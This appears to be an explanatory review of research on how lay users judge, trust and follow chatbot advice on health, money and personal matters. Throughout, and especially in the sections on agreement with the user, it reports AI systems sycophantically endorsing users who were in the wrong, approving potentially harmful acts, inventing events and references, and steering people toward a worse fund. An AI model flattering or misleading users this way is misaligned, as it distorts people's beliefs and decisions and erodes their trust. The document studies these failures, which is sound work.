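If lay readers miss errors that experts see, the two groups should rate the same answers differently. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 questions that patients had asked on a German website. The researchers collected answers from the website's doctors and from the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023. Sixty-four patients rated how friendly and useful the answers were. Three specialists in each field did the same, and also rated whether each answer was correct and whether its advice was potentially harmful.

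Both patients and specialists preferred ChatGPT's answers. At least one specialist flagged 16 of its 100 answers as potentially harmful. Specialists rated the flagged answers less useful than the rest (an average of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.59), but patients found them just as useful. Most of the flagged answers recommended too much treatment or too little, or left out information the patient needed. To spot one of the problems, a patient would have had to know that gallstones larger than three centimetres are more likely to lead to cancer.

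The contrast between specialists and patients is less stark than it looks. A specialist who has just flagged an answer as harmful will naturally give it a lower score, whereas patients' scores were compared with the specialists' flags. For 15 of the 16 flagged answers, only one of the three specialists saw harm. Armbruster and colleagues also asked patients only whether an answer would have helped them, not whether it was correct or harmful.

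Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found a similar gap with newer models. Five physicians and ten lay people, whose average age was about 25, rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians considered ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm. The lay people rated all three models favourably and about equally, much as relatives of young patients in Shanghai had rated four older chatbots. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten lay people are too few for a firm conclusion, and they too did not rate accuracy, only trustworthiness, clarity and how easy the advice was to act on.

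Patients don't always rate chatbots highly. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a patient panel compared chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. When the message concerned a medical decision, the panel rated the chatbot's reply slightly trustworthy at best in 49% of ratings, compared with 7% for physicians' replies. When the message asked for general information about the illness or its treatment, there was no significant difference. The panel also found the chatbot's replies about decisions less complete, so patients can evidently notice some gaps, but the ratings don't show whether they noticed the dangerous ones.

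Expert judgment is also an imperfect standard. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and ordinary users rated AI answers above those from licensed therapists. A friendly tone may partly explain this. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier studies, notes that answers rated more empathetic sometimes had more potential for harm. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts disagreed with each other most about answers on suicide and self-harm, so a lay reader who disagrees with an expert's label on such an answer is not necessarily wrong.

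### Harm and correctness

An answer can be largely correct and still be harmful, like the reply about the ten-week-old baby. The specialists in Armbruster and colleagues' study rated the flagged answers 3.84 out of 5 for correctness on average, where 4 meant "mostly correct".

We don't know to what extent lay users judge harm separately from correctness. Shekar and colleagues asked lay users whether answers were valid, and Denecke and Gabarron asked whether answers were accurate, but neither team asked whether following the advice could hurt someone.

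In Denecke and Gabarron's study, one of the right answers about the child with a fever sounded more confident to participants than any of the other 14 answers, at 5.84 out of 7, and 75% of people judged it accurate. Yet their willingness to follow it averaged only 4.95, the widest gap between perceived confidence and willingness for any right answer. This hints that people may hold back when a child's health is at stake, even from advice they believe. If so, they were reacting to the danger of the situation rather than to the advice, which was right.

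## What do people take as signs of good advice?

A parent who can't tell whether a reply about fever is medically correct can still see that it is long, well written and matches what they expected. These cues help only if correct replies have them more often than incorrect ones.

### Length and detail

People have some reason to treat length as a sign of good advice. Someone who knows a subject well usually has more to say about it, and a long answer has more room for exceptions, such as one that applies to a ten-week-old baby.

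In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written them. They tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was "too brief".

Length was a poor guide to the quality of the chatbots' answers. When asked about passengers' rights after a bus delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words, ChatGPT and DeepSeek just over 900 each, and LeChat 386. The researchers did not find Gemini's answer better in proportion to its length. The shortest answer was no safer, because LeChat had based it on the rules for flights rather than buses.

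The study had only three evaluators, all academics who study communication technology rather than lay users. It describes patterns in their comments and scores but does not isolate the effect of length. Still, the evaluators missed errors even though they knew the purpose of the experiment. One question was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators reported a problem.

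*Trust Me on This*, a user study from 2026, showed people two answers to the same question, one of which was objectively better. Many preferred the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Preferring the clearer answer can be reasonable, because a frightened parent can do little with advice they can't follow, but it is a mistake when that answer leaves out the instruction to call 111.

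*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how the detail and confidence of AI responses affect what people believe. In the experiment, 304 Americans used a slider to show how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and set the slider again. The responses varied in how many facts, statistics and citations they contained, and in how confident they sounded. Detailed responses with a medium level of confidence changed beliefs the most. Because "detail" included citations, the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the references. The researchers measured movement towards the AI's position, which may not be movement towards the truth.

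### References

A reference should be a better cue than length, because the reader can check whether it supports the claim. But chatbots often mention a source without linking to it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for a deadline but doesn't link to the notice. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot replies from real conversations, each paired with the user's next message. In about three-quarters of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Among those replies, 31.9% appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The real gap may be narrower, because the saved conversations may lack some links that users saw.

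Studies disagree about whether people judge an answer by its number of citations. *Search Arena*, a 2025 analysis of AI systems that search the web, found that users preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a model of users' preferences. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. But *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that although people trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, they trusted five no more than one. They also trusted answers less when the citations were random.

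A likely explanation is that a random citation is obviously off the subject, while many of the irrelevant ones in *Search Arena* were harder to spot. Some sources were loosely related to the subject, and others differed subtly from what the chatbot claimed, so a reader would have to open the source to notice the mismatch. Oliveira and colleagues found an extreme case in which Gemini described a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels that never took place, and cited credible references about topics that such a summit might have covered.

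References are more informative when people can easily check them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that analyses data and links its claims to the steps that produced them. People who got these links tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who got no explanation. A medical guideline takes longer to check than a short chain of calculations, so the benefit may be smaller for health advice. References may also matter little for personal advice. In *Trust Me on This*, they raised trust on factual and technical questions, but participants largely ignored them on subjective ones.

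### Fluency and confidence

When people write advice, good prose can be a sign of education and care. Oliveira and colleagues found that their evaluators' scores stayed mostly positive even when the content was biased, contradictory or out of date, and they attribute this largely to fluent writing. They did not test the effect of fluency separately, which would have been difficult with chatbots. Chatbots almost always write fluently, so fluency can't help a user tell a chatbot's good answers from its bad ones.

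Confidence could be a more useful sign, since an assistant could sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. But people may respond to stated certainty whether or not it is justified. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made decisions with an AI system's help felt surer of those decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. They also felt surer when its advice was correct, by about 0.14 points. Both differences were small.

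Sounding more certain doesn't always make an AI more persuasive. Wu and colleagues found that very confident responses shifted the strength of people's beliefs but led fewer people to change sides. Words such as "clearly" and "without a doubt" may put off someone who disagrees. Participants sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it. They did so more when the AI expressed low confidence.

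Wu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check an answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. Evidence from real conversations is weaker. Biswas and Lin found that uncertain wording was linked to both requests for evidence and outright disagreement, but only slightly more strongly to the requests. How an assistant expresses doubt also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting its errors.

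An assistant can also show doubt by declining to answer. If it declines when it is unsure, the answers it does give deserve more confidence. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) did not seem to reason this way. They perceived no more confidence in the definite answers of an AI that sometimes declined than in those of one that always answered, whether the answers were genuine or invented.

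### The source's label

A licensed nurse has passed exams and can lose the licence, so the label "licensed nurse" is some evidence that the advice is good. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested how much such labels matter. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. They told some participants that the adviser was a licensed nurse, others that it was an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and the rest that it was ChatGPT. The advice did not depend on the label.

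On a five-point scale, the advice scored 3.53 for credibility when it was labelled as coming from the human nurse, 3.13 when labelled as coming from the AI nurse, and 3.21 when labelled as coming from ChatGPT. The study excluded anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so labels may matter less in ordinary life, where people don't always notice them.

The difference between the AI nurse and ChatGPT was not significant. Landrum and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted ChatGPT because it was familiar, or assumed that a general chatbot knew enough medicine. Participants may also have been right to give the label little weight, because a company can call any chatbot a nurse without the qualifications a person would need.

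The more sceptical people were of conventional medicine, the more competent they tended to rate the AI nurse, but the correlation was weak (0.18) and came from an exploratory analysis. If it holds up, a medical label on a chatbot may appeal most to people who are reluctant to see a doctor and so are less likely to have its mistakes corrected.

### Fit with intuition

Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched what most people would expect. In the scenario about diet and cholesterol, the intuitive advice was to eat less saturated fat, and the counterintuitive advice was that full-fat dairy is fine but carbohydrates should be cut. In the scenario about chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the person's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The researchers considered the counterintuitive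 advice accurate in both cases.

Participants rated intuitive advice as more credible than counterintuitive advice (3.46 versus 3.12). The gap was 0.20 points for advice about diet and 0.48 for advice about chest discomfort. On average, whether the advice was intuitive affected credibility about as much as whether the nurse was human or AI. It had a larger effect than the type of nurse on whether participants thought the person should follow the advice, with a gap of 0.28 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.16.

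Landrum, interviewed in *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026), called the preference for intuitive advice a clear example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. In the chest scenario, the preference may also reflect reasonable caution. Going to hospital with acid reflux wastes an evening, but someone who stays at home with a heart attack may die, so a person who can't tell which is happening has good reason to demand more evidence before accepting the reassuring answer.

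The experiment included no advice that was intuitive but wrong, so it doesn't show how well intuition matches quality overall. As Landrum told Dolan, it did not test whether people can tell right medical advice from wrong. Intuition probably works well for people who know something about the subject. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were familiar with a problem judged an AI's answer most accurately when they saw only the answer, while people who had no idea how to solve it did better with an explanation. Lay users are more often in the second group, and the advice they most need may surprise them, such as the rule that a mild-looking fever in a very young baby is urgent.

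### Agreement with the user

Agreement from someone with nothing to gain is some evidence that a view is right. Agreement from an AI assistant is weaker evidence, because users' questions often reveal which answer they hope for, and the assistant may have been trained to give it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) studied how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The researchers used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts. They chose only Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

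The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one case from the study in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. In the top-voted reply, a person explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

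Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because humans affirmed none of the actions in the Reddit posts, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. The gap on those posts was 51 points. On the general questions, humans affirmed 39% of users' actions and the gap was 48 points, so the models would have affirmed about 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts, which included copying a former supervisor's signature onto documents.

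These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 general questions, so models mostly avoided a verdict. Companies have also since replaced the models tested, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of its models to the next.

If an assistant sides with people in the wrong as often as it did on the Reddit posts, its approval is weak evidence that someone behaved well. For example, if 200 people asked whether they had behaved well and half had not, the assistant would side with 51 of the 100 who were in the wrong. Even if it also sided with all 100 who were in the right, 51 of the 151 people it reassured, or 34%, would have been in the wrong. Its criticism would be far more informative, because everyone it criticised in this example would have been in the wrong.

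### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how sycophantic advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat.

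The table shows the estimated difference between people who got agreement and people who got criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, "human" or "AI" adviser | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
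| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the sycophantic adviser's competence and integrity more. They rated its reply as better even though it had made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

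The second experiment also shows that labelling advice as AI-written gives people limited protection against being swayed by it. All the replies came from an AI, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them. Those participants gave higher ratings for quality and trust, but the label made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

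The experiments compared endorsement only with criticism, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral condition, we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The effects were also smaller there than in the imagined disputes.

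*Science* published an exchange about the study in July 2026. In a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the life scientist Shaoshuai Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect but questioned the comparison with humans. He argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave face to face, where they also flatter one another (quoted in Simanaitis's 2026 blog post, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). He also warned that less sycophantic assistants might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

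Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. Their study compared the models with people who had no stake in the dispute, and the results held when paid online workers replaced Reddit users. They left open whether close friends would agree more or less often than strangers.

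Meng's first objection affects the estimate of how much more sycophantic AI is than people, but not the three experiments, which compared agreement with criticism directly. His second objection is harder to dismiss. The first experiment showed that a warm tone did not account for the effects on people's judgement, so an assistant could in principle be kind and still disagree. But participants preferred replies that agreed with them, so a company that makes its assistant more critical may lose some users to a competitor.

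### Whether users recognise sycophancy

Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) that people know chatbots can flatter. His team was surprised that users don't realise the flattery makes them more self-centred and more dogmatic about morality.

Recognising sycophancy in a particular reply is harder. Participants rated sycophantic and critical models as equally objective, and Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford's account infers that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. This goes slightly too far, because each participant used only one version and had nothing to compare it with, and because someone who sincerely believes they behaved well will see agreement as an accurate judgement. But that belief also makes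 sycophancy hard for them to notice.

The wording can make sycophancy even harder to spot, because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship. Without gushing praise, such a reply can seem neutral. This is risky because, in the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

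### How users rate real conversations

Laboratory ratings might not reflect what people value in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real conversations with Claude. The study used an AI classifier to look for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. For example, if a user with vague symptoms fears they have a rare disease, and Claude confirms without caveats that they do, the potential for false beliefs is severe.

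In about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025, Anthropic found severe potential for false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle or health and wellness. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by sycophantically validating what the user had suggested, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY".

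Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings. This difference makes sense because users can quickly learn from a partner's angry reply that a message was a mistake, but can hold a false belief for years without any such feedback.

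This evidence is limited because users who rate conversations may not be typical, and they probably rate mainly the unusually good or bad ones. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more balanced reply. The low ratings after regretted actions are also partly a result of the method, because the classifier often used expressions of regret to identify those cases. The high ratings for false beliefs don't have this problem and are more worrying, because they suggest that satisfied users may have been misled.

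### When a shortcut stops working

All these cues may be reasonable shortcuts. Nobody has time to verify every answer, and people have long judged doctors, books and websites partly by presentation. Users also don't accept everything. Biswas and Lin found that users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges that involved a checkable claim. People who focus their scrutiny on doubtful or important answers may be using their time well.

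The objection is right about shortcuts in general, but a particular shortcut's value depends on who produced the text. Suppose that 60 of every 100 health pages on the web are sound, and that 80% of the sound pages (48) and 40% of the unsound ones (16) are carefully written. A reader who trusted only carefully written pages would be right 75% of the time (48 out of 64), compared with 60% for a reader who trusted every page.

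Careful writing can help readers judge human advice because it takes effort, and people who know a subject are more likely to make that effort or find it easier. A chatbot can produce polished text in seconds whether or not its answer is right. Suppose a chatbot always writes well and is right 95% of the time. A reader who trusts only its well-written answers will trust all of them and be right 95% of the time, the same as if they had ignored the writing. It is still sensible to trust most of its answers, but the quality of the prose gives the reader no reason to trust one over another.

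Judging advice by cues such as polish can do harm when an assistant is better at some subjects than at others. If it were right about fevers 95% of the time and about pensions only 70% of the time, but its answers were equally polished, users could not tell the difference from the polish. Relying on cues can also lead people to reject a correct answer because it is short, tentative or surprising.

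Training may make these cues even less reliable. Developers use people's ratings to train assistants, so a feature that raters like can become more common in wrong answers as well as right ones. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened with agreeing with users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew for being too flattering.

Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this is not inevitable. They tested a preference model, which scores replies so that developers can use the scores to train an assistant. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that disempower the user. The replies it picked were about as disempowering as the average reply.

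Some cues, such as a link to a page that supports the advice, remain informative because a chatbot can't produce them as easily. A chatbot can write "according to NHS guidance" above any advice, even if the NHS page contradicts it, so the parent of the ten-week-old baby could learn little from the phrase alone. With a working link to the fever guide, they could find the instruction to call 111 that the reply had left out.

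## Do people follow advice they distrust or cannot assess?

Distrust protects people only if it changes what they do. Experiments that record decisions as well as opinions suggest that distrust often has little effect on behavior, and that people also follow advice they cannot check.

### Preferring one adviser, following another

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) compared people's preferences for AI or human advisers with their behaviour in two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants first rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average was about 57, slightly on the human side. They then played an investment game with real money at stake, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round they chose how much to invest, received advice from either an AI or a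 human, and made a final choice.

On average, people moved 43% of the way from their initial estimate towards the adviser's (a weight of advice of 0.43). They gave AI and human advice about the same weight, even though they preferred human advisers.

People with a strong preference took more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred. But people's stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did. Musso and Kappes point out that stating a preference involves comparing two advisers, which taking advice does not. Each player in the game had only one adviser, much like a parent who can't reach a doctor at night.

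*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three paid experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when they could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. According to the paper, this was because people were unsure what AI could do until they saw its recommendations.

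Other evidence suggests the opposite. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones. The meta-analysis found that people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but considered AI advice equally valid when they only had to evaluate it. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan that a human had recommended.

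The stakes may explain part of the conflict, because the meta-analysis also found people more open to AI advice when little depended on it. Participants in the investment experiments stood to lose only a few pounds in a game, so the results may overstate how readily a parent who prefers doctors would follow a chatbot's advice about a sick baby.

The charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found the reverse pattern. People trusted the AI advisers more than the human ones but donated about the same amount with either. This may be because the advice was similar. In the chat logs, when advisers proposed a sum, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. The AI also affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged it outright. Advice that endorses someone's plan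 gives them no reason to change it, so an unchanged decision doesn't prove that they resisted the advice.

### Acting on personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people act on AI advice in their own lives, which a game also can't show. It reports a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The trial, run mainly by the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the British population.

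Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about their situation, and then discussed a problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and practical advice, and whether they included the participant's own details, which made eight versions. A ninth group talked to the model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

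Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice they received. In the hobby group, which had also received suggestions, 59.5% said they had followed them. People may misremember what they did or say what they think researchers want to hear, so the true share who followed personal advice could be well below three-quarters. But if both groups exaggerated equally, exaggeration can't explain the gap of 16 percentage points between them.

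Giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This is unexpected because Landrum and colleagues found that people considered counterintuitive health advice less credible. Surprising advice may be less believable on average but more useful to those who believe it, since they have probably already tried the obvious remedies.

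There was no clear link between how safe people judged the advice to be and whether they followed it. Safety worries may still have affected their decisions by changing their intention to follow the advice, which was included in the same analysis and was a strong predictor.

Luettgau and colleagues then examined whether people were more careful when more was at stake. An AI system rated how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming the advised action was. These ratings were not clearly related to whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% did so even in the high-stakes groups. The seriousness of the problem mattered a little more. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems and least likely when they described the problem as very severe, but 62% still did.

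The researchers see a possible miscalibration, because people did not rely on the advice less when the consequences were greater. But if GPT-4o's high-stakes advice was as sound as the rest, people had no reason to follow it less often, although they had more reason to check it first. Some of the advice about severe problems may also have been to see a doctor, and following that advice is cautious.

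The trial could not test whether people would refuse unsafe advice, because a second AI system screened each message before participants saw it and replaced any it flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the blocked messages and judged that 0.09% of everything the model had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

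The trial also measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires on subjects such as mood, anxiety and sleep. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the two groups did not differ at the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who had not, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something in their lives may both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is.

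Well-being after three weeks is a rough measure of whether the advice was good, because advice to leave a job or end a relationship can be right and still make the next month miserable. But the result undermines the idea that people follow a chatbot's personal advice because it reliably makes them feel better than an ordinary chat would.

### Good answers lost in conversation

People can follow good advice only if they get it and recognise it. The Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested this with scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. On their own, the models identified the conditions about 95% of the time, but people who used the models did so less than 35% of the time. According to a University of Oxford summary, they made no better decisions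 than people who used online searches or their own judgement.

In roughly 60% of cases, the model could have identified the condition but did not lead the person to it. The university's summary describes communication failures in both directions, from person to model and from model to person.

Participants often didn't know what information the model needed. A parent who types "my baby has a fever, what should I do?" leaves out the baby's age, so even a model that can state the rule for young babies may give the standard advice for an older child.

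The replies also often mixed good and poor recommendations, and people struggled to identify the best course of action. Suppose a chatbot tells the parent that the cause may be a cold, an ear infection or something more serious, and suggests plenty of milk, a night's rest and a call to 111. The parent might follow the first two suggestions, which are easy and reassuring, but not make the call, which is the part that matters.

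Such a mistake is hard to classify as relying too much or too little. Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards a single recommendation, but a conversation can contain several, of different quality. Even someone who trusts the chatbot completely has to choose between them.

Participants in the Oxford study were acting out a scenario, and people with real symptoms might give the chatbot more detail or leave out something embarrassing. Newer models may also be better at asking for details that users leave out. More medical knowledge alone would probably have helped little, because the models in the study could already identify nearly all the conditions.

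### Following advice that is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied a simpler situation, in which an AI gives one clear answer, usually a wrong one. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Only some participants had access to the AI's answers, but all of them could answer "I don't know".

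People rarely declined to answer when they could consult the AI. In one experiment, they declined 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for people without it. Across all the groups that received no payment for accuracy, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. One experiment also asked people how confident they were. Among those not paid for accuracy, confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

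If people had used the AI's answers only when they had no idea themselves, they would still have got about 27.5% of the questions right. Their score instead fell to 9.2%, which suggests that they gave up about two-thirds of the correct answers they could have given on their own.

In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering made sense only when a participant was more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that repeated these rules before every question, participants with the AI declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, which implies that they got about 76% wrong and lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions. Participants without the AI declined 41%, got 27% right and lost about 3 cents.

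Having money at stake made people more careful. In the same experiment, people who could earn or lose money consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions and got 16% of their answers right, compared with 5.3 questions and 11% for those who could not. So people could override the AI when they had a reason to, but they still did much worse than people who never saw its answers.

AI advice can evidently affect people who didn't seek it out. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, 1% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% for people without the AI.

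Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the decision to rely on it may still have been sensible, since participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. If chatbots had usually given them correct answers before, they could reasonably have expected one here. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often answered the same questions correctly, though all three failed on the hardest, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

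That defence works best for people who had never seen the film. People who remembered the right colour had some reason to doubt the AI, yet many seem to have abandoned their own answer. The rise in confidence is also a concern, because people who feel sure have little reason to check. But the researchers have not tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right. Film trivia also has none of the consequences of advice about health or money.

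### When following is sensible

The best argument for following AI advice is that it is usually right and the person asking usually knows less. Suppose someone would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly alone, and an assistant would answer 95 correctly. If they always follow the assistant, they will get five questions wrong instead of 40. Each of those five mistakes is overreliance, but always following the assistant is still a good habit unless one of the mistakes is disastrous.

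Trading records offer some support for this argument. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of an American wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in 2024. Investors who adopted it shifted 7.6 percentage points away from individual shares and towards index funds, which spread money over many companies. Baldinger estimates that this reduced the yearly return they lost to poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified. Some investors may have started using the assistant because they had already decided to reorganise their savings, which would exaggerate its estimated effect.

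An average gain from advice doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, since they would also gain by following everything a good adviser says. To separate sensible reliance from overreliance, a study needs a question with a known right answer, good and bad advice assigned at random, and a comparison group that decides alone.

Most of the experiments lack at least one of these. The personal-advice trial had no right answers and filtered out harmful advice. Musso and Kappes measured how far people moved but not whether they were right to move. The Oxford study had right answers and a comparison group, but the quality of the advice depended partly on what each person typed. Marcoccia and colleagues gave people almost only wrong advice, so they could show that people follow wrong advice but not whether they follow good advice more.

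*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) met all three conditions. Participants chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One charged a smaller commission on each payment, and the other took a smaller share of the final value.

Suppose fund A takes £1 from each monthly payment and 5% of the final value, while fund B takes £4 and 1%. For someone who pays in £100 a month, the part of each payment that survives the fees, before any growth in the index, is:

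fund A: (100 − 1) × 0.95 = £94.05

fund B: (100 − 4) × 0.99 = £95.04

The index multiplies both amounts equally, so fund B is better whether the market rises or falls. For someone who pays in £50 a month, fund A is better, by £46.55 to £45.54. Fund A is better for payments below £75.25 a month, and fund B for payments above it. The right choice therefore doesn't depend on luck or appetite for risk, but few people would see it at a glance.

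In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted a randomly chosen fund. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that the study had 3,700 participants and that 64% chose correctly without advice. The researchers found that the chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The table shows how many people chose the promoted fund.

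| Fund the chatbot promoted | Chose it without advice | Chose it after the chatbot's advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The better fund | 64% | 88% |
| The worse fund | 36% | 65% |

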